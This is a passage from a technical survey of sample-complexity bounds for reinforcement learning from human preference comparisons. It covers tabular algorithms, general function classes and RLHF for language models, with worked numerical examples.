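| PEPS using every arrival (Corollary 8) | HS²A/ε² | H²S²A/ε² + S⁴AH³/ε | 400,000 | 402 million |
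| P2R, comparing immediate rewards | H²S²A²/ε² | HSA/ε² | 4 million | 20,000 |
| Joint estimation from whole trajectories | HS²A²/ε² | H²S²A²/ε² | 800,000 | 4 million |

The last row applies a 2025 theorem for general function classes to the tabular case, as explained below. The table leaves out the von Neumann winner results, because their ε measures a difference in win rates. It also leaves out BSAD, whose bound depends on the gaps between the best move and the others.

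No method in the table needs both the fewest answers and the fewest steps. Among the methods that work without a simulator, PEPS with a preset accuracy needs the fewest answers but the most steps. P2R needs no more steps than learning with visible rewards, but it needs many more answers than PEPS, and they must come from people who can judge immediate rewards.

### When the lower-order term is the larger one

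Comparing the two versions of PEPS by their leading terms alone exaggerates the difference in steps. In the example, the leading term is 100 million for Corollary 6 and 2 million for Corollary 8, a factor of 50. Both bounds also contain S⁴AH³/ε, the term for learning to reach each state, which is 400 million. With this term included, the second version saves only about a fifth of the steps.

In Corollary 6, the leading term is larger when ε is below 1/S, or 0.05. In Corollary 8, it is larger only when ε is below 0.0005, and at that threshold each term is already 80 billion steps. The "lower-order" term therefore determines the bound in Corollary 8 for any accuracy someone might request on a problem this small.

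The term comes from EULER, the algorithm that PEPS uses for navigation. Chen and Zhang report that the best regret bound for visible rewards now holds for any number of episodes, with no start-up term of this kind. Replacing EULER with a newer algorithm might therefore reduce the number of episodes needed for navigation. The proof for PEPS also needs a regret bound that gets smaller when a state is hard to reach, so someone would have to check that the replacement has one.

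The simulations' largest budget on the random problem was at most 160 episodes, or 800 steps and 80 answers. The bound in Corollary 8 is about 500,000 times that many steps, and even the lower bound of 4,000 answers is 50 times the number used.

This is consistent with the lower bound, which applies only to the hardest problem of a given size. The simulations also had no target accuracy, and their rewards averaged 1 per step, so an error of 0.1 mattered less than it does on the table's scale. In one of the two main settings, the simulated person almost never made a mistake.

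### What the slope constant costs

The formulas in the table omit the slope factor, which can be larger than everything they include. The next table gives its size for a logistic link at temperature 1.

| Largest difference in reward | How often the better option wins | 1/α | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.1 | 26 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 485 million |

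If the reward at each step can reach 1, the total rewards of two five-step trajectories can differ by 5. A factor of 1/α² then makes the bound 22,600 times larger.

The number of answers is this high partly because of the proofs. The 1/α² comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which treats every answer as if it were as unpredictable as a coin toss. But almost all answers agree near the ends of the logistic curve, and at temperature 1 the variance of an answer equals the slope. A learner that uses this lower variance can estimate a difference with a number of answers proportional to 1/α, which is 150 instead of 22,600 in the third row. This number still grows exponentially with the difference.

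Much of the rest comes from comparing options with a poorly chosen reference. Suppose two options are worth 4.5 and 5, and the learner compares each with a reference worth 0. The two options win 98.9% and 99.3% of the time, and the learner needs about 7,600 answers in total before the gap between these win rates reaches two standard errors. If the learner compares the two options directly, the better one wins 62.2% of the time, and about 63 answers are enough.

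A dueling bandit compares options directly in this way. Suppose it finds an option that no other beats with probability more than about 1/2 + ε/4. Under the logistic model, no other option is then better by more than about ε. Finding such an option takes on the order of 16/ε² answers per option, whatever the range of rewards. The same holds for PPS when transitions are deterministic, with ε/H in place of ε. When outcomes are random, win rates may not agree with values, and the learner may have to measure large differences.

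### How SE-POPO avoids the exponential factor

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* addresses the same problem for language models. For each prompt, the language model writes two responses, and a person picks one according to the Bradley-Terry model. With only one decision per prompt, the learner has no transitions to learn. Rewards can differ by up to R_max, which can be large in practice. If a question has a single correct answer and people prefer it 99.99% of the time, the logistic link implies a reward gap of 9.2, and 1/α² is about 100 million.

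Earlier algorithms for this setting often compare the current model's response with one from the original model. As the current model improves, it wins nearly every time, and the answers reveal little about how to improve it further. The algorithm in the paper, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent in stages:

1. Start with the original model as the opponent.
2. Train a policy to win as often as possible against that opponent. While training, favour responses that might have a high win rate, where earlier algorithms favour responses that might have a high reward.
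3. Make the resulting policy the new opponent, and repeat about R_max times.

Each stage makes progress even if the opponent is poor. When the best response is far ahead of the opponent, it almost always wins, so a policy that wins nearly as often must also be well ahead. A response that wins 90% of the time leads by 2.2 in reward. After enough stages, the opponent is good enough that win rates against it separate the best responses. The proof shows that if a response leads the opponent by at most 1, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R_max times its shortfall in win rate. The conversion factor therefore grows linearly with R_max instead of exponentially.

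If preference probabilities are linear in d known features, the full bound is about dR_max⁷/ε² samples, ignoring the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. R_max⁷ is larger than 1/α² until reward differences reach about 6.6, so this bound improves on one with a factor of 1/α² only when rewards are large.

An experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model supports the argument about opponents. It used iterative DPO, a standard preference-learning method, instead of SE-POPO, and a reward model instead of a person. After two rounds, training on pairs from the current model and training against the original model gave nearly the same win rate over the original, 86.95% and 86.83%. The average reward was higher with pairs from the current model, at −3.35 compared with −4.09.

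For a small table of prompts and responses, running a separate dueling bandit for each prompt would also avoid the exponential factor. SE-POPO matters more when there are too many prompts for that. The paper leaves multi-step problems to future work, so it doesn't remove the slope constant from the bounds for multi-step tables.

### How many answers are unavoidable

Xu and colleagues give the lower bounds of SA/ε² answers and HSA/ε² steps without proof, and describe them as a straightforward translation of Dann and Brunskill's result for visible rewards. Translating the bound on answers takes some care, because a learner can run any number of episodes without asking a question, and can learn the transitions that way. A lower bound on answers therefore needs a problem in which the rewards are hard to learn.

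In one example problem, the first move leads at random to one of n states, and only the action taken there matters. In each of these states, one hidden action earns 2ε more than the others. A policy that misses the hidden action in more than half the states loses more than ε.

With a linear link of slope m, choosing the hidden action changes the chance of winning by only 2mε. By the same reasoning as for a single dueling bandit, it takes about 1/(m²ε²) answers to check one action in one state. Each answer involves at most two of the nA state-action pairs, and the learner has to check a fixed share of the pairs, so the total is at least of order nA/(m²ε²). The other steps need only one state each, so n can be close to S when S is much larger than H. If m is treated as a constant, the lower bound is of order SA/ε².

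This problem doesn't require many steps, because the learner could visit each pair once and then ask about the same recordings repeatedly. The lower bound on steps comes from a different kind of problem, with hard transitions, so there may be no single problem that requires as many steps and as many comparisons as the two lower bounds.

PPS needs H² times as many answers as the lower bound because it chooses each action to within ε/H, since the errors at all H steps could add up. In the problem above, only one step matters. The problem becomes harder if we put S/H states at every step and let the hidden action in each state earn 2ε/H more than the others. A policy that misses more than half of the hidden actions again loses more than ε.

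Each hidden action is now H times harder to detect, so the learner needs about H²/(m²ε²) answers that involve any given pair. But a comparison of two whole trajectories involves up to 2H pairs at once. Dividing by this leaves a total of order

HSA/(m²ε²).

In the example, that is 20,000 answers (again treating m as a constant), between the stated lower bound of 4,000 and the 100,000 that PPS needs. This calculation is a sketch, not a published theorem about comparisons. If it is correct, one factor of H in the gap comes from the difficulty of the problem itself. The other comes from how PPS uses its answers, since each answer helps it choose a move in only one state, although the trajectories may pass through many.

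### Learning from one outcome per episode

A lower bound for a related kind of feedback suggests the same rate. In that setting, the learner receives one number at the end of each episode instead of a comparison, either the total reward or a noisy version of it. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) proves that worst-case regret over K episodes is then at least of order H²√(SAK). The paper lets each step's loss reach 1 and reuses the same S states at every step. Converted to the table's scale, the bound corresponds to HSA/ε² episodes.

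The correspondence isn't a proof, because their result concerns regret and lets an opponent change the losses between episodes. Ren and Xie's lower bound for offline data concerns the final policy. It is H⁴/ε² trajectories when the total reward can reach H, or H²/ε² when the total reward is at most 1. With one state per step and two actions, HSA/ε² also grows like H²/ε².

Lower bounds of this kind can carry over to comparisons. Suppose each episode ends in success with probability equal to its total reward, and in failure otherwise. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (2025) uses single yes-or-no outcomes like these in a lower bound. From two such outcomes we can produce an artificial answer by preferring the successful episode and tossing a coin if the outcomes match. The first episode then wins with probability

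1/2 + (its total − the other's total)/2,

which is exactly a linear link of slope 1/2. A learner that could manage with few comparisons of fresh trajectories could therefore manage with twice as many outcomes. So if learning from outcomes takes many episodes, learning from comparisons must take at least half as many answers.

Lancewicki and Mansour also have an algorithm that reaches their lower bound when the learner knows the transitions and SA is at least H² in their units. The learner can rank the actions in a state by the average total of the whole episodes that pass through it. This works because what happened before the walker reached the state doesn't depend on the action it takes there, so on average it adds the same amount to the total for every action. PEPS, by contrast, needs people to ignore everything before that state.

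Their results also show how loose an upper bound can be. For unknown transitions, an earlier algorithm by Cohen and colleagues has a regret bound of H⁵S⁶A^(5/2)√K, and Lancewicki and Mansour lower this to H³S√(AK). For the same example problem, the first bound converts to about 2 × 10¹⁶ episodes and the second to about 2 million.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* gives a more worrying result for a family of two-step problems in which the transitions are known and the rewards depend on d hidden parameters. If the learner sees the reward at each step, about d²/ε² episodes are enough. If it sees only the total reward, the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with d, even for an accuracy of 0.1.

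Learning can be much harder when the learner sees only the total reward instead of the reward at each step. Let x be a number between −1 and 1 that is positive only when the first action is close to a hidden direction. Suppose the first step earns (1 + x)/3 and the second earns (1 + max(−x, 0))/3. A learner that sees the first reward can calculate x from it. The total is (2 + max(x, 0))/3, which is 2/3 for every action that isn't close to the hidden direction. A learner that sees only totals therefore has almost nothing to guide its search, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the dimension d.

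This result doesn't apply to small tables. The same paper gives an upper bound of about CdH³/ε² episodes for learning from outcomes, where d now measures the size of the function classes and C is the coverability of the problem. Coverability measures how well a single distribution over state-action pairs can cover everything that any policy might do. In a table with S/H states at each step, the uniform distribution gives every pair a probability of H/(SA), and no policy can give a pair a probability above 1. C is therefore at most SA/H. A full table has SA/H entries at each step, so d is also about SA/H, and the bound becomes

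HS²A²/ε².

This bound is polynomial in S and A, so the exponentially hard problems must have exponentially many state-action pairs, too many to list in a table.

The paper proves a bound of the same form for comparisons of whole trajectories under the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the last row of the earlier table. The bound in the example is 4 million steps, about 100 times fewer than for either version of PEPS, because it has no large navigation term. But this figure omits a factor that depends on the steepness of the link function. Because every comparison uses trajectories from a fixed reference policy, this factor may grow exponentially with the range of rewards, as it did for the models that were repeatedly compared with a weak opponent. The algorithm must also search over all reward and value functions together, which the paper describes as computationally inefficient.

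### The gap that remains

A brief search of papers published since 2025 found no matching upper and lower bounds for learning from comparisons of whole trajectories in tabular problems. The closest recent result may be *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025), which combines an offline dataset with new comparisons. Its bound on the expected shortfall implies that about pS²AH³/ε² episodes are enough, where p is the probability that the offline data fail to produce a nearly optimal policy. Good offline data can make p small. If the data don't help, the bound has a factor of S² instead of the S in the visible-reward benchmark. The bound also applies to average performance over the problems that the learner considers likely in advance, so it doesn't guarantee the same performance on the hardest one.

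The sketched lower bound looks achievable when the link is linear and the learner knows the transitions. With a linear link, the average answer when a trajectory is compared with a fixed reference policy is the trajectory's total reward, up to a constant and a scaling factor. The learner could therefore give these answers to Lancewicki and Mansour's algorithm as noisy reward totals. If their analysis carries over, then on the table's scale about HSA/ε² answers would be enough when SA is at least H³, which would match the lower bound. The example doesn't meet this condition, since SA is 40 and H³ is 125. The argument fails for a logistic link, because average answers are not proportional to differences in reward.

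## Replacing tables with general function classes

The tabular bounds all grow with the number of states, so they are useless when the states are camera images or pieces of text. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels can take 2^10,000 forms, and a learner will probably never see the same one twice. It can only learn by using what it finds out about one state to draw conclusions about others.

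Theorists replace tables with a function class, a set of candidate functions that the designers choose before learning starts. One class might contain the possible reward functions and another the possible transition probabilities. Almost every result assumes realizability, meaning that the true function is in the class. The bounds then replace S and A with two measures of the class. The first is its size, usually the logarithm of the number of functions. For an infinite class, the covering number replaces the number of functions. It is the number of functions needed to approximate all the others. The second measure is the eluder dimension, which limits how many surprising inputs the learner can meet before it identifies the true function.

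### What became of the tabular methods

A tabular learner can measure its uncertainty by counting visits. After n visits to a state-action pair, its estimate for that pair is off by about 1/√n. With a function class, the learner keeps every function whose squared differences from the best estimate sum to at most some β over all past inputs. Its uncertainty about a new input is the largest difference between the predictions of any two of these functions at that input.

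Visit counting is a special case of this rule. If the class is a table and the learner has visited an entry n times, a surviving function can differ from the estimate there by at most √(β/n), so two surviving functions can differ by at most 2√(β/n). Over T rounds, these differences sum to at most about √(βNT) for a table with N entries. For a general class, the bound is about √(βdT), where d is the eluder dimension. This replacement came from outside preference theory. Russo and Van Roy published it for bandits with visible rewards six years before Novoseller and colleagues' regret guarantee.

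Two other ideas come from a tabular paper, *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021). *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2024) describes the method in *Dueling RL* as eliminating policies that look worse than the best and choosing pairs to compare by a rule from experimental design. The rule picks the two policies whose average features differ most in the directions the learner knows least about.

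In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) extended both ideas to general function classes. They credit the tabular paper with inspiring their set of surviving policies, but not their rule for choosing pairs, which is also very similar. Wang and colleagues' P-OMLE keeps a set of surviving models instead. This resembles policy elimination, but they adapted it from OMLE, an algorithm for visible rewards.

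| In a table | With a function class | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to each state-action pair | Disagreement among surviving functions, limited by the eluder dimension | Exact special case, taken from bandit theory |
| Policies not yet ruled out | The same in Chen and colleagues' algorithm; surviving models in P-OMLE | Stated debt in the first case, resemblance in the second |
| Most uncertain pair of policies | Most uncertain pair of survivors in Chen and colleagues' algorithm; one optimistic policy against a fixed trajectory in P-OMLE | Resemblance |

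PPS and PEPS run a separate dueling bandit in every state. This approach has no counterpart for general function classes because it would need many visits to each state.

### Learning arbitrary preferences

Chen and colleagues model preferences without assuming a hidden reward. Each function in their preference class gives a probability that the first of two trajectories beats the second, and the true probabilities only have to match one of these functions. Their Assumption 3.1 is that some policy, known as the von Neumann winner, wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. Wang and colleagues point out that this always holds because the policy may randomise, even though the assumption resembles the requirement for a Condorcet winner.

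The algorithm, Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP), does the following in each episode:

1. Fit a preference function to all earlier answers by least squares. Keep every function close to it on the pairs that people have already compared.
2. Fit a transition model to all earlier trajectories, and keep the models close to it in the same way.
3. Keep every policy whose estimated win rate, plus an allowance for uncertainty, is at least 1/2 against every possible opponent.
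4. Among these policies, choose the two whose comparison is most uncertain. Play both and ask a person which trajectory is better.

Least squares needs a numerical target. When rewards are visible, a learner can fit its transition model by predicting the value of the next state, but here it sees no rewards and so has no values to predict. PbOP therefore constructs a target for each state-action pair, using the function of the next state on which the surviving models disagree most. If one model predicts that a move usually leads left and another that it usually leads right, the target is 1 for states on the left and 0 for states on the right. Chen and colleagues note that others had used similar targets in reward-free exploration. PEPS similarly creates a reward for reaching a state.

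Steps 3 and 4 together keep the regret low. Suppose the learner plays policy π, and let b be its uncertainty about comparing π with the von Neumann winner π*. Since step 3 kept π, its estimated win rate against π* is at least 1/2 − b. The true rate may be lower by up to another b, so π* beats π by a margin of at most 2b. With high probability step 3 also kept π*, so the learner could have chosen π and π* as its pair, and the pair it did choose is at least as uncertain. The loss from each policy is therefore at most twice the uncertainty of the comparison the learner is about to test, and the eluder dimension limits the sum of these uncertainties.

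The regret over K episodes is, up to logarithms, at most of order

√(d_P H K log N_P) + √(d_T K log N_T).

Here d_P and N_P are the eluder dimension and covering number for transitions, and d_T and N_T are the same quantities for preferences. Neither term contains the number of states.

When both classes are linear in known features, with p features for transitions and q for preferences, the bound simplifies to about p√(HK) + q√K. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of p√K + q√K, using the conversion from yes-or-no outcomes to artificial comparisons described in the previous section. The two bounds differ by a factor of √H in the first term, which they suspect a finer analysis would remove from the upper bound.

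In the four-by-four grid, the choice of class greatly affects the transition term. If the designers know nothing about the transitions, the class needs a parameter for each of the S²A = 512 transition probabilities. With ε = 0.1 (as a win rate), the transition term is then about 157 million episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. If they know that every move goes astray with the same unknown probability, two parameters are enough and the term falls to 2,400 episodes. The preference term is about 8,100 episodes for a linear link and the nine numbers that route comparisons can determine.

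Chen and colleagues measure regret by how often π* beats the policies that the learner plays. When preferences form a circle, low regret doesn't guarantee that the learner has found a policy that is hard to beat. The von Neumann winner for the cleaning robot ties with each of the three trajectories, so a learner that always played C would have zero regret, although B beats C 60% of the time.

If a hidden reward explains the answers and transitions are deterministic, low regret also means high reward. With a logistic link at temperature 1 and total rewards that differ by at most 5, the shortfall in reward is at most about ten times the shortfall in win rate. The link's slope has a larger effect on the eluder dimension. For a link applied to q features, Chen and colleagues bound this dimension by about qr², where r is the link's steepest slope divided by its flattest. In the same example r²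 is about 1,400, so the preference term in the number of episodes grows by that factor.

They also let the learner play n policies in each episode and have people compare every pair. For a given accuracy, the preference term then requires about n times fewer trajectories. But each episode takes n(n−1)/2 answers, so the total number of answers stays about the same. The method helps when trajectories are hard to collect, as in robotics.

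The main obstacle to using PbOP is computation. Step 3 compares every policy with every possible opponent, and a policy may base its choices on the whole history of the episode. On the four-by-four grid, 19 histories end in a cell with a choice, which gives 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, deterministic policies, compared with 512 if choices depend only on the current cell. On the ten-by-ten grid there are 2⁴⁸⁶¹⁹. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave an efficient algorithm to future work.

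### P-OMLE, step by step

Wang and colleagues' P-OMLE does assume a hidden reward. Like P2R, it needs a known link function with slope constant α and a class of reward functions that contains the true one. It also needs such a class of transition models. It works as follows:

1. Play any policy once and keep the resulting trajectory, τ⁰, as a permanent reference.
2. Search all policies and all surviving models for the combination in which the policy's value exceeds the reward of τ⁰ by the most.
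3. Play that policy once and have a person compare the new trajectory with τ⁰.
4. Play one or more exploration policies to learn about transitions. In many problems, the policy from step 2 is enough.
5. Keep the reward functions whose likelihood, given all the answers, is close to the highest. Keep transition models by the same rule, using the recorded trajectories. Return to step 2.

Step 2 subtracts the reward of τ⁰ because comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every reward. Without the subtraction, the learner would favour reward functions with a higher constant, even though no comparison could support that choice.

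The search optimistically selects the most favourable model that still fits the data. With high probability the true model remains among the candidates, so the predicted lead over τ⁰ is at least as large as the best achievable lead. If the policy falls short of that prediction, the selected model must have been wrong about something the policy does, and the new data are evidence against that model. The eluder dimension again limits how often this can happen.

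Theorem 8 bounds the total value lost over T rounds by a term for learning transitions plus a term of order

(H/α)√(d_R T log(|R|T/δ)),

where |R| is the number of reward functions and d_R is their eluder dimension, allowing for an unknown constant. For problems in which the transition term also grows like √T, the number of comparisons needed for an ε-optimal policy is, up to logarithms, about

H²d_P E² log|P|/ε² + H²d_R log|R|/(α²ε²).

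E is the number of exploration policies per round, |P| is the number of transition models, and d_P is now a generalised eluder dimension for those models.

Wang and colleagues present this linear growth in d_R as an improvement on P2R, whose comparison count for whole trajectories grows with the cube of d_R. The improvement is smaller than this suggests, because log|R| usually grows with the number of parameters too. If d_R and log|R| are both about d, P-OMLE's preference term is proportional to H²d² and P2R's count to d³, so P-OMLE needs fewer comparisons only when d exceeds H². That isn't the case on the grid, where d is 9 and H² is 36. P-OMLE also needs a comparison in every round, so its count includes the rounds spent learning the transitions, which P2R's count doesn't.

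P-OMLE has two further drawbacks in practice. Step 2 searches over every policy and every surviving model at once. P-OMLE also always compares against the same τ⁰, a weakness that SE-POPO avoids only for problems with a single decision.

### Adding noise instead of searching

Wu and Sun observe that several earlier algorithms with good regret bounds, including PbOP, are impractical to compute even for tables. Part of the difficulty is that people judge whole trajectories. Errors at different steps may cancel out or reinforce each other, so the learner's uncertainty about a trajectory's total reward isn't the sum of its uncertainties about each step. Value iteration works one step at a time, so it can't maximise a bonus based on this uncertainty.

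Wu and Sun's algorithm, PR-LSVI, replaces the bonus with random noise. It applies to linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. In each round, it estimates the reward parameters by maximum likelihood and adds Gaussian noise to them, with more noise in the directions that past comparisons have tested least. The noisy parameters still define a reward for each step, so the algorithm can use value iteration. It also adds noise to its value estimates, then runs the policy with the highest estimated value and compares it with the previous round's policy. Wu and Sun argue that this is better than drawing both trajectories from the same policy, because those may be nearly identical.

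PR-LSVI asks a human to compare two trajectories only when randomly drawn reward functions disagree enough about which is better. Wu and Sun want to save questions because human feedback is scarce, and they mention that OpenAI's InstructGPT used only about 30,000 pieces of it. If regret over T rounds grows like T^(1−b) for some b up to 1/2, the number of questions grows like T^(2b). With b = 1/2, regret grows like √T and the learner may ask in every round. Lowering b to 1/4 reduces the number of questions to about √T, but regret then grows like T^(3/4).

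A table is the special case in which d = SA, and Wu and Sun say that PR-LSVI is the first algorithm to combine efficient computation with a worst-case regret guarantee even for tables. However, the regret bound has a very large term that doesn't grow with T. This term contains d^(17/2)H^(11/2), which is about 3 × 10¹⁷ with 40 state-action pairs and five steps, even without the term's factor for the link function. The two policies in a round can together lose at most 10, so the bound is no better than the trivial bound of 10 per round until the learner has played more than 10¹⁶ rounds.

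*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) also uses randomness, but its algorithm learns the values of actions directly. The algorithm starts with a probability distribution over candidate value functions and updates it after each answer. In each round, it draws one function, plays the policy that is best under that function, and compares it with the previous round's policy. Regret is at most of order H√(dTβ). The factor β is proportional to κ² = 1/α² and contains the logarithm of the size of the class. The Bellman eluder dimension, d, applies the eluder idea to the errors that a candidate value function makes in a step of value iteration.

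The √T rate depends on the strong assumption that the function class contains every mixture of functions the updates could produce, as well as the result of applying a step of value iteration to any of its members. A linear class already contains the mixtures, because a mixture of linear functions is linear. A finite class may have to be enlarged to include them. There are 2^T possible sequences of T answers, each with its own mixture, so the logarithm of the enlarged class's size may grow in proportion to T. The regret bound then grows like √(T × T) = T, which no longer guarantees that the learner improves. Feng and Fu acknowledge this problem and leave open which other classes remain manageable.

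Their analysis also assumes the transition probabilities are known. When these are unknown, they suggest counting how often each action in each state leads to each next state. This relies on visit counts, as in the tabular case, which don't work when states rarely repeat.

Feng and Fu give κ as 2 for the logistic link, but the slope of that link is at most 1/4, so κ is at least 4. Wu and Sun give the correct value, 2 + e^H + e^(−H). Feng and Fu's proof also treats the updated distribution as if it were the maximum likelihood estimate. A random draw from the distribution can be far from that estimate, so the theorem needs a more careful argument.

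### When the number of parameters isn't fixed

All the linear results require the designers to supply a fixed list of features. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, instead use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. The learner then assumes only that similar pairs have similar rewards and transition probabilities. A kernel acts like an infinite list of features of decreasing importance, and the learner can estimate more of them as it collects more data.

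In each round, their algorithm PROSTO plays two policies from the same starting state and receives one answer. Like PR-LSVI, it explores by adding noise. The noise is a random smooth function drawn from a Gaussian process. Pavlovic and colleagues explain that a bonus for the whole trajectory wouldn't work, because the learner has to choose an action before it knows which trajectory will result. PROSTO's computing time is polynomial in the number of rounds.

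The assumption behind their rate is that the importance of the j-th feature falls at least as fast as j^(−β) for some β above 1. Regret over K rounds then grows like K to the power

1 − (β − 1)²/(2β(β + 1)).

For the widely used Matérn kernels, β = 1 + 2ν/D, where ν measures smoothness and D is the number of coordinates that describe a state and an action. The table shows the results for ν = 5/2. Its last column gives the factor by which the number of comparisons must grow to halve the average loss per round.

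| Coordinates D | β | Growth of regret | Extra comparisons to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | K^0.80 | 33 times |
| 10 | 1.5 | K^0.97 | about a billion times |
| Limit of very smooth functions | unbounded | K^0.50 | 4 times |

Pavlovic and colleagues emphasise that regret grows more slowly than K for every Matérn kernel, so the average loss eventually goes to zero. With ten coordinates, though, it falls too slowly for this guarantee to matter. The bound also still contains the slope constant, for logistic answers and differences in total reward of up to H.

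### A language model's answer as one decision

Fine-tuning a language model fits into this theory in two ways. The simpler one, which SE-POPO also uses, treats the prompt as the state and the complete response as a single action. The problem is then a contextual dueling bandit with too many actions to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens.

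Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from a reference policy π₀, typically the same model before preference training. The learner then maximises

expected reward − (1/η) × KL(π, π₀),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new policy and the reference. A larger η means a weaker penalty.

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that regret against this penalised target grows only like log T. In each round, their algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference, and a person compares them. The algorithm then refits the reward function by maximum likelihood and switches to the policy that is best under the new estimate, without any bonus or added noise. The paper also proves the same rate for arbitrary preferences, with the equilibrium of a penalised game as the target.

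Because of the penalty, the learner doesn't have to search for good responses that it might never produce. The best penalised policy picks each response with a probability proportional to π₀ × e^(η × reward), where π₀ is the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this probability is between e^(−η) and e^η times the reference probability. The reference policy therefore already tries every response that the best policy uses, at least e^(−η) times as often as the best policy does.

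The penalty also reduces the loss from small mistakes. Suppose there are two responses, worth 1 and 0, which the reference picks equally often, and η = 1. The best penalised policy picks the better response 73.1% of the time. If the learner overestimates the gap by 0.1, it picks that response 75.0% of the time and loses about 0.001. If it overestimates the gap by 0.2, it loses almost four times as much, 0.0037. So the loss is proportional to the square of the error. After t answers, the squared error is about 1/t, so the total loss over T rounds grows like log T. Without the penalty, the loss may be proportional to the error itself, about 1/√t, and the total then grows like √T.

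The regret bound has the form

e^η × d × log(NT/δ),

where d is an eluder dimension and N is the number of candidate functions. The factor e^η is harmless for a strong penalty but very large for a weak one. Suppose the reference picks equally among 1,000 responses, one of which is better than the rest. To be sure that the penalty never costs more than 0.1 in reward, whatever the gap between that response and the others, the designers would have to set η to about 44. The factor e^η is then above 10¹⁹. The log T rate is therefore a result about learning to stay near a good reference policy. It doesn't give a cheap way to find the highest reward.

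Wu and colleagues' simulations used six actions, artificial answers and η = 1, so e^η was only 2.7. Regret grew at a similar rate with and without optimism, and was slightly higher without it. These tests don't cover weak penalties, for which the reference policy would rarely produce the best responses. The slope constant is missing from the bound because Wu and colleagues limit rewards to between 0 and 1. With a wider range, the constant would matter as much as it does elsewhere.

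### A language model's answer as many steps

In the multi-step version, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt followed by all the tokens so far. Transitions are deterministic and known, because choosing a token adds it to the end of the text. The learner can also continue from any partial response, as with the simulator that PPS needs, so it needs no episodes to learn how to reach a state, and PEPS's large navigation term would disappear.

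Deterministic transitions also remove most of the conflict between win rates and rewards. As with the von Neumann winner discussed earlier, if a hidden reward explains the human answers, no model can win more than half its comparisons against one that always gives the highest-reward response.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* contains a simpler algorithm for deterministic transitions. An action's value is then exactly its immediate reward plus the value of the next state. Subtracting the next state's value from the action's value gives the reward for that step, and adding up these differences gives the total for the trajectory. The learner can therefore predict total rewards from a candidate value function, without a separate class of reward functions. The class of value functions also doesn't have to be closed under steps of value iteration, as the paper's general algorithm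 requires. With random transitions, the difference also depends on which state happens to come next, so it no longer equals the reward.

The bound for the simpler algorithm is about CdH⁴/ε² episodes when the total reward is at most 1, one factor of H more than for the general algorithm. C is a slightly stricter version of the coverability defined in the previous section. The theorem covers numerical outcomes, not comparisons, although the same value differences would predict which of two trajectories a person prefers.

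Exploration remains hard in this version. Each partial response can arise in only one way, so the states form a tree whose size grows exponentially with the length of the response. If only one long response earns a reward and the function class contains no information about where it is, the learner has to search an exponential number of branches, even if it knows the transitions. To avoid this, the learner needs either a class that relates responses to one another or a reference policy that already produces good responses fairly often.

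A common approach is to fit a reward model first and then optimise the language model against it. Wang and colleagues argue that without a good existing dataset, collecting enough comparisons for the reward model is at least as hard an exploration problem as reinforcement learning. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* gives an example where separating reward fitting from policy optimisation can fail. If the learner fits one reward model and is optimistic only about values, an error in that model can keep the learner in a region where its trajectories never reveal the error, so it may never find a good policy. The paper's main algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward and value functions together.

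The link function causes the same difficulties as in a table. A learner that infers rewards from answers still needs the correct link function, and a larger function class can't compensate for a wrong one. PbOP and the version of greedy sampling for arbitrary preferences avoid this by learning win rates, but their goal is then a policy that is hard to beat. The slope constant also still matters for language models, because one long response can be much better than another.
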